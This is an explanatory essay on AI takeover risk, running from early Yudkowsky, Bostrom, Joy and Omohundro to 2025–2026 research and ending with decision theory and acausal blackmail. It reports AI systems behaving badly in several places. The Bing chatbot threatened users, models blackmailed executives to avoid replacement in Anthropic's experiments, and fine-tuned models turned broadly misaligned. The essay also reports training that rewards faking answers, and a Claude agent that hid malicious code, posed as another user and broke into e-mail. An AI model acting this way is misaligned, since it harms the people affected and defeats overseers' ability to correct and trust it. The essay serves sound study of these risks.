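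He was more worried about people who wanted to write human survival into the machine as a rule. If they defined "human" too rigidly, he warned, the machine might keep people alive for unimaginable ages, forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. The harm would come from a badly written rule rather than from hatred. Bostrom thought the risk slim and suggested letting people overrule the machine by a democratic vote.

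### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt, in 2000, concerned the third premise. It occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. One was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky could answer that if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect anyone's wishes either. But people with such wishes would have a reason to oppose his project, and he did not want Atkins to regret helping him. So he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give the machine in case it found none for itself.

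He thought at the time that he was fixing a small flaw. He later wrote that his reasons for starting did not matter. The important change was that he now had to treat morality as something an engineer must specify in detail, rather than leave it for the machine to find.

He gave up the second premise later, some time after 2002, though he is not sure of the year. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says the idea came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence and saw that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

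An artificial mind of this kind needs a model that predicts the results of its actions and a function that ranks those results. If its builders change the ranking, it will use the same model to pursue different results. For example, if a programmer reverses the scores a chess program gives to positions, the program will try to lose. It still looks just as far ahead and uses the same chess knowledge, so improving either one makes it better at losing.

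A defender of the second premise could still reply that goodness is unlike a chess score because a mind that truly understood it would be moved to act on it. Bostrom's wicked geniuses count against this, although they may understand less about goodness than they think. The idea of an optimization process doesn't settle what every possible mind would do, nor does it show that a superintelligence would be hostile. But Yudkowsky's plan had relied on a guarantee that intelligence would bring goodness, and he lost that guarantee once he could describe a powerful machine in which the two weren't linked.

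He then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose equipment, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The likely reason is that his early designs gave the machine interim goals to pursue until it discovered the true one. A machine that never discovered the true goal would keep accumulating such equipment forever.

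### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to fear the singularity after hearing about it from people who looked forward to it. He met Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of his next book before it came out. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and it disturbed him that someone he respected expected them soon. He also read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. Joy largely accepted their forecasts but did not share their optimism.

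In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Robots and engineered organisms might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also one day misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge, without the rare materials and large organisation needed to build a bomb. Joy thought the only realistic answer was "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

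Joy took hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. But this precedent is less comforting because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected relinquishment outright. He now agreed that a badly made AI could kill everyone. But he thought that Joy, in writing "we", assumed a unity that humanity did not have. Even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach first of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone programmer in a basement.

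Delay would also make the problem harder, because faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it good. The people who eventually build one might therefore be less careful if it takes longer to arrive.

Yudkowsky compared two policies using invented figures. The first, a ban, has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger and a 95% chance of leaving people with a 90% risk of extinction. The second accepts a 20% risk. The ban's total risk is 85.5%, though many people would prefer it because it offers some hope of complete safety. The comparison depends on the figures. If a ban had an even chance of working and left a 30% risk if it failed, its total risk would be 15%, making it the better choice.

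Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed to build a Friendly AI before anyone built another kind. By "Friendly" he meant an AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, however powerful it becomes. He wanted its designers to think like bridge engineers, who plan for far heavier traffic than they expect. He thought they should assume that the AI might become superintelligent within hours and that they would get no second chance. Even so, by his own later account, in 2001 he still regarded Friendliness mainly as something to do "just to be sure".

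At first, Yudkowsky's fear of vast cruelty was a reason to build a superintelligence quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the singularity about, which led to the Singularity Institute. In 2001 he still wanted the institute to build the first superintelligence itself, and he hoped that this AI would then prevent anyone from coercing anyone else. Without such a guardian, he thought, powerful AIs might divide space into territories with unbreakable defences, and sooner or later the rulers of one would create and torture trillions of victims whom nobody could rescue.

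### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil took Joy's warning seriously and devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers. But he objected that giving up whole fields of research would deprive people of cures and wealth. He also argued that only a totalitarian government could enforce such a ban, and that the work would move underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building tiny machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

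These objections are stronger for biotechnology and nanotechnology, where defenders can hope to match attackers, than for AI. Kurzweil conceded that no purely technical strategy was sure to work against a superintelligence, because a greater intelligence could always find a way round safeguards devised by a lesser one. For the same reason, Vinge had doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined.

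Kurzweil put his hope in merging with the machines. If AI grew out of human society and people joined it to their own brains, he argued, it would reflect human values because it would be human. But he expects human-level AI by 2029 and does not expect people to have connected their brains to computers on a large scale by then, so for some years the machines could be ahead of people who had not yet merged with them. Human values also may not be enough, since they have not prevented people from treating weaker groups very badly.

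### De Garis and the war over the machines

Hugo de Garis, who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, feared people more than machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike machines trillions of times more capable than a person. "Cosmists" would see building them as a sacred duty, while "Terrans" would refuse to accept any risk that the machines would exterminate people. Since nobody could undo an artilect once it existed, the Terrans would have to strike first, and the war would kill billions with the weapons of the late twenty-first century.

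De Garis carried on with his work. He counted himself a Cosmist, although he was torn about it and feared for later generations.

The war de Garis predicted could happen only if progress were slow. The two sides would need decades to form, arm themselves and lose hope of a compromise, whereas a takeoff like the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 would be over before anyone could raise an army. De Garis also assumed that the Terrans would have to choose between war and surrender, but countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty and inspection, though imperfectly, without a world war.

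### What they say now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with when they train it, and the book argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people even if it did not hate them. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence, inspections of large collections of AI chips, and a ban on publishing research that would make AI more powerful. If a country built a dangerous data centre anyway, they want other countries to be ready to destroy it.

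This is relinquishment, which Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001. Since then, inspection has become more practical, because the most advanced AI systems now need huge numbers of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and inspectors could count them. The larger change is that he no longer believes anyone can make a superintelligence safe in time. He now sees the 20% risk in his old comparison as a near certainty, so he prefers even a ban with a small chance of success. Someone who still puts the risk at 20% has much less reason to agree with him. His old worry also remains, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a secret project would need.

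Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a Turing Award winner, also defends a version of Moravec's view. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he argued that digital minds will inevitably succeed people. He began by saying that nobody can speak for all of humanity and enforce a common policy, much as Yudkowsky had argued against Joy. Sutton then said that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He suggested that people could choose to think of these beings as their offspring. Even if he is right that they will take over, the comparison does not fit successors that kill people, because parents do not usually expect that of their children.

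Kurzweil has changed his mind least. When other researchers called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful systems, he declined to join them because he thought the proposal was vague and anyone who obeyed it might fall behind those who did not. In his 2024 book, he still predicts that humans will merge with machines.

Sam Altman's views have moved in the opposite direction to Yudkowsky's. In February 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity was under way. In 2023 he suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in the subject and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

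## Whether a superintelligence would be malicious, indifferent or cruel

Hugo de Garis feared a war between people over superintelligent machines, while Yudkowsky came to fear a machine that would use up everything within reach without hating anyone. Neither described the hostile machine of science fiction, which wants people to suffer. The difference affects who would be in danger, because a machine that only wanted raw materials would have no reason to treat its opponents worse than its supporters.

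### A machine that hates

The best-known fictional model of a malicious superintelligence is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", published in the magazine *IF* in March 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a supercomputer to run a third world war. The American one becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures for more than a century. The narrator and another captive kill the other three out of mercy, and he then kills her too. AM turns him into a shapeless creature that cannot kill itself.

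Ellison explained AM's motive as revenge. People had given it a mind and enormous power but left it a mass of electronics that could not move. This motive requires AM to mind being trapped, blame people for it, and value their pain above anything else it could do with the planet. Revenge is plausibly useful among humans because a reputation for retaliating deters attacks. But AM has nobody left to deter, so it must want revenge for its own sake, and a military computer would have no obvious reason to want that.

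AM also needs its victims alive, which sets malice apart from most other ways a superintelligence could harm people.

| Route to harm | What the machine is after | What the route requires |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Human suffering or death for its own sake | Some process that gives the machine this goal |
| Indifference | Something that has nothing to do with people | Great power, and a use for things that people need |
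| Cruelty as a means | A concession from somebody | Someone who cares about the victims and can give the machine what it wants |
| Cruelty on orders | Whatever its owners want | Cruel owners and an obedient machine |
| A reversed goal | The opposite of human welfare | A nearly correct description of human welfare, with an error in its direction |

### Why indifference would be enough

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in a 2010 Singularity Institute paper that a superintelligence would more plausibly endanger people through indifference than malice. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would resent their low status, as a primate might. They were more concerned that a superintelligence would take the scarce resources people need to live. It might collect all the solar, chemical and nuclear energy it could and use it for its own goals,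 and people would then be unlikely to survive. Stephen Hawking later compared this to engineers who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam and drown the ants in an anthill there without hating them.

This argument relied on work by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he asked what a machine would do if it competently pursued almost any goal. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to break into other people's computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to protect its goal, because it would stop trying to win if someone rewrote it. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers had explicitly counteracted them.

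Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated why an agent would protect its goals with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. A benevolent machine should likewise protect its benevolence, so this drive makes good goals as durable as bad ones. But it also gives a machine with bad goals a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good goals than it seems, at least if the machine is clever enough to plan such a deception.

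In 2012 Nick Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis, which developed the point he had made to the young Yudkowsky in 1998. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that loves people and equally for one that hates them, like AM, so the case against malice needs another step. A goal of making people suffer has to refer to people and to suffering, and has to rank more suffering as better. Very few possible goals do this, so malice would be extremely unlikely if the goal were chosen at random. But developers choose goals deliberately, and they try to build machines that understand people and care about their welfare.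 The goal of such a machine would already refer to people and their suffering, and would differ from a malicious goal only in ranking less suffering as better.

One objection to the claim that indifference would be deadly is that a machine with the whole solar system at its disposal would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them. This is a fair reason to doubt that extinction is certain, but a truly indifferent machine would have no such preference and would not accept even a tiny loss for people's sake. People might also be in more danger earlier on, when the machine was still confined to Earth, because they could switch it off or build a rival and it would gain a good deal by getting rid of them.

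### Whether the wish to dominate comes from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and earlier essays, he argued that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence in general. In his view, humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection made them compete, and engineers have no need to copy that in a machine. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that a machine that did not evolve would have no instinct to survive or to rule.

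This objection works well against Ellison's story but less well against Omohundro, whose chess robot has no instincts. In an online discussion of the article, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is one point and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot would earn 0.99 points on average if it left the person alone, and a full point if it could disable the person first, so the best plan for fetching coffee includes disabling the person.

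LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid not to include safeguards, and that once the robot had delivered the coffee it would no longer have any reason to protect itself. He is right about the example, where a penalty of 0.02 points for disabling anyone would outweigh the gain of 0.01. But the penalty has to exceed whatever the machine stands to gain and cover every harmful way of getting the same result, including locking the person out of the room or hiding the switch. A machine with a lasting task, such as running a company, would also keep its reason to protect itself, because the task doesn't end.

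Pinker also replied that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. It probably would be, but as Bostrom had pointed out to Yudkowsky, a mind can understand what is good without acting on it.

So the disagreement is partly about whether developers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend. None of these writers had much evidence about this, and the language models built since then complicate the sceptics' case. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of ambition, spite and revenge. A model could therefore pick up these motives, or at least a habit of acting them out, without having evolved.

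### Why some writers still take cruelty seriously

A suffering risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Many of the writers who work on these risks are connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. They mostly accept that a superintelligence is more likely to be indifferent than cruel, but they worry about cruelty because they think it could be far worse than extinction. By this reasoning, an outcome ten thousand times as bad as extinction deserves as much attention even if it is ten thousand times less likely. People who do not think anything could be that much worse will reach a different conclusion from the same probabilities.

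Tobias Baumann, in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), separates suffering that arises as a by-product from suffering that somebody intends. By-product suffering could be vast without any cruelty, and factory farming is a precedent. For example, an indifferent machine might run billions of simulated minds to test its theories of psychology, and if those minds could feel, the machine would have no reason to spare them pain.

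A machine could be cruel without hating anybody if it used threats to get what it wanted. Suppose one superintelligence cares about people and another wants some of its territory. The second could threaten to torment people unless the first gave way, and might then carry out the threat to keep its future threats credible. The threat works only because the first machine cares about people, so giving a machine kind goals also gives its rivals something to threaten. It is a separate question whether a threat could also work on people who lived before the machine existed.

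A superintelligence would need no unusual traits to carry out cruel orders. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in a 2020 essay that malevolent people, among whom they counted Hitler, Stalin and Mao, could do much more damage with advanced AI. Tyrants have always depended on guards and soldiers who might refuse an order, and they eventually die. Machines that never refused would remove the first limit, and a ruler might hope to remove the second by having machines continue his policies after his death. Making AI obedient would increase this danger.

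A reversed goal could produce something close to AM by accident. OpenAI made an error of this kind in 2019 while training a small language model to write text that people rated highly. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the training favoured the lowest ratings. The same bug flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the writing natural, and the model continued to produce fluent English. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it was over.

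The mistake did no harm, and anyone who read the output would have noticed it. A superintelligence might hide a reversed goal, though, and a single such error would be enough to give it one. Yudkowsky has suggested that designers keep early AI systems far from any full description of human values, so that no single error could turn a good machine into a torturer. However, a machine that knows less about what people value is more likely to damage it.

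### Chatbots that sounded malicious

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. It told a philosopher that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message. It also told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the system, and within days it limited each one to five exchanges. The chatbot's behaviour looked more like improvised drama than a plan, since it could search the web but had no means of carrying out its threats and never tried to.

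In a more informative experiment in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. When asked unrelated questions, the model then sometimes produced claims that AI should enslave humans, or advice that could get people hurt. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions the researchers had selected, whereas the original model never did. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

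*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise in the control experiments, where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples contained the same flaws, but in answer to a request for bad code, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. The apparent intention behind it seems to matter, as if the model had learned that it was the sort of assistant that secretly sabotages people's work.

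Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 requests per subject. Bad advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, and good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

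*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes emergent misalignment to narrow training that wears away a model's safety training. That cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about the same result from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. A score cannot teach a model how a villain talks, so the model must have learned that earlier.

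Wang and colleagues then examined GPT-4o with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million "features", each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. They called the most powerful one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. Some reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

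Later work broadly agrees. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the pattern for the bad character in models before the narrow training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7% to 27% of the features shifted, and that most of the largest shifts had no obvious connection with good or bad behaviour. But features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in every model, while those for empathy and for refusing requests became less active.

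These results weaken the comforting argument that a machine would have to be built to hate before it could act hatefully. GPT-4o praised slavery without being asked to. The model had learned from human writing what a villain is like, and a modest amount of training on something else was enough to make it act like one.

On the other hand, the misalignment was shallow enough that Wang and colleagues could remove it from the model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 200 harmless examples. A mind that was set on human suffering and understood its situation would presumably resist such a change, as Gandhi would refuse the pill. Most of these tests also consist of single answers to questions, so they cannot show whether a model would pursue a cruel aim over weeks. However, a model that was only playing a villain could still harm people if it had the tools to act out the part.

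### Blackmail as a means to an end

Unlike Betley's models, which produced malicious words for no purpose, the models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, *Agentic misalignment*, did harmful things for a reason. Researchers gave 16 leading models control of e-mail at fictional companies, where each model read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and had a secret to hide. In the main version, the researchers also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

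Most of the models resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. The rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 80% for several others, and zero for Llama 4 Maverick until the researchers changed the prompt slightly. Nobody had told the models to do harm, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before going ahead.

The researchers had deliberately ruled out honest alternatives, for example by implying that employees had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Anthropic says the models were "generally not eager to cause harm" and preferred ethical means when they had any. They did nothing harmful when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Their cruelty was a means to an end, since a machine that hated people would not have needed this pressure to cause harm.

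Omohundro's argument predicts roughly this behaviour, since a replaced machine can no longer pursue its goal. But some models misbehaved even when their replacement would have pursued the same goal. They may have been protecting themselves because characters in their training text do so. If so, Zador and LeCun were right that the urge to survive comes from evolution, but wrong that machines would not acquire it.

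### Whether stories about evil AI make AI worse

Anthropic reached a similar view of its own models in May 2026. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as believing that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". On this account, the scenario resembled the opening of stories in Claude's training data, and Claude continued it as those stories do.

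The technical report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It attributes the misbehavior mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When Claude had to act on its own with e-mail and other tools, it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, and the researchers thought science fiction was the most likely source. In a test that supports this explanation, the AI misbehaved considerably more often when they gave it a name other than Claude, as though the safety training applied only to the Claude character.

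Researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave) and fiction about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that good examples help, but not that bad examples caused the blackmail.

Showing the model examples of good conduct in similar situations worked better when the examples explained the AI's reasons. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong reduced bad behaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%, while examples that included the reasons reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of explained examples 28 times the size.

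According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 "never engage in blackmail" in the blackmail test. This is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained both on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on blackmail, but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on.

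Testing whether text about bad AIs makes models worse requires training models that differ only in how much of that text they are trained on. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four fairly small models, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus several billion tokens of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. Each model was then given thousands of scenarios and had to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

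| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With extra text about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With extra text about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra text about bad AIs was more than half a million times as long as Ellison's story, but it had only a small effect in the first set of scenarios and none in the second. This suggests that no single writer's work would make much difference. Text about good AIs had a much larger effect, and it carried over to scenarios that the added documents did not cover.

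A model guessing at random between two options would choose the bad one half the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary text is only slightly better than chance. That model may have had little idea of how an AI should behave, rather than any leaning towards evil. The filter also removed text about good AIs, so the drop to 31% does not show that text about evil AIs in particular caused the bad choices.

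Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model first trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about good AIs. But the model trained on extra text about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned a clear concept of it. When the researchers added the bad text late in training instead of throughout, some of the harm lasted.

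The models were weak by 2026 standards, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The experiment supports writing more about AIs that behave well, but gives little support for suppressing stories like Ellison's. It measured choices such as seeking power and escaping control. A model that learns from fiction to avoid shutdown has picked up only part of AM's character, and Omohundro expected AIs to develop that part anyway.

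### Christiano's warning about high scores

The most prominent recent warning of an AI takeover does not depend on AI being evil. It came from Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In the first of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

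A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. These figures are one expert's judgements and are not based on a calculation.

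Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, stressed that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for wanting to help. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 tasks, and the grader spots only half of all faked answers. A model that admits it can't solve the other 20 scores 80, and one that fakes them scores 90. Training therefore favours faking, and the effect grows as the work becomes harder for people to check.

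Christiano's example came from a safety test of Claude by the UK government's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done, created a second identity to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code, and broke into a maintainer's e-mail. Christiano described the maintainers as an obstacle the agent had run into. Nothing in Field's account suggests that the agent wished them harm, and it would presumably have left them alone if they had approved the code.

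Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Models rewarded in training for cheating on real coding tasks became more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious in the way that models trained on bad advice had.

Cheating on a task is still far from taking over the world. A model that aims for a high score on its current task may have no further goal when the task ends, like LeCun's coffee robot. Christiano's fear requires at least some systems to develop longer-lasting aims, such as keeping their scores high from then on, which would give them a reason to take control of whatever does the scoring. Developers can also improve the graders. Patel reports that Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence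 under control.

If he is right, many people might die, either during the takeover or afterwards because they could not keep the environment habitable. The Singularity Institute described the same danger in 2010 and gave a more specific account of how the machine would acquire its goals. Such a machine might well threaten people who could still affect its score, but it would gain nothing by tormenting those who no longer could, unless the threat of doing so had somehow been useful to it earlier.

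## How a future mind could be said to threaten or bribe people now

Some writers on decision theory think that a machine that does not exist yet could influence people now, if those people correctly predicted how it would treat them. An ordinary threat reaches its victim before the victim decides what to do. The future machine could not send people a message before they acted, and nothing it did later could change what they had done. These writers call an exchange that relies only on such predictions "acausal trade", and a threat that does so "acausal blackmail". The ideas grew out of older puzzles about predictors and copies. In 2010, the LessWrong user Roko used them to argue that a future AI might punish people for failing to help it.

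### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known of these puzzles in 1969. A player sees a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is usually right has already studied the player and gone away. Before leaving, it put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

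Let R be the chance that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes only the closed box can expect, on average,

R × $1,000,000

A player who takes both boxes gets the $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong:

$1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher average payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives averages of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

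Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest average of this kind, which is the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Taking both is $1,000 better either way, so a causal decision theorist takes both, however good the predictor is, and usually gets $1,000.

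Evidential decision theorists do better here, but someone can exploit them with a misleading correlation. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) discusses a case called "XOR blackmail". A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her that he has sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. Paying would mean that the house has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But the payment doesn't remove any termites. Being someone who pays only means that she gets such letters when her house is sound, and loses $1,000 each time.

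### A copy in the other room

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the textbook advice is to defect.

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, in an identical room. The two will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her choice has no effect on the copy. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1.

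Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to avoid this result. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were determining the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation is carried out. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which presents a later version of the idea, compares the two players to calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both calculators show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. Likewise, if the player's reasoning ends in "cooperate", so does the copy's, and each of them gets $10. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the player's reasoning is good enough to serve as the copy, so the player takes one box. Termites are not a model of the woman's reasoning, so she keeps her $1,000.

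Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further. An agent that follows it acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000 if you are someone who would have paid him $5 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the $5. You can no longer win the million, but an updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average. A machine that punished people for their past actions would need the same willingness to give something up for a result it can no longer affect.

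Real people are not exact copies. With the prizes above, cooperation has the higher average only if the two players' choices match more than 62.5% of the time. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a game for twenty people based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. Each ends up with $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Hofstadter argued that similar, rational players should cooperate because they should see that they will all reach the same answer. But when he tried a game of this kind on twenty friends in 1983, fourteen defected.

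### What each player must know

Agents that follow what Yudkowsky calls logical decision theories cooperate only when the other player's choice depends on their own. They do not cooperate out of goodwill, so if such an agent knows that the other player will cooperate whatever happens, it defects and takes the $15. For two such agents to cooperate, each must therefore know enough about the other to tell that it will cooperate and would not have cooperated with a defector.

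Computer programs could know this by reading each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a simple program that cooperates only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. A single extra space in the opponent's code would make CliqueBot defect. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other before it can act.

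Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. Under the theorem, if a standard system of arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this about the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that they cooperate. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate.

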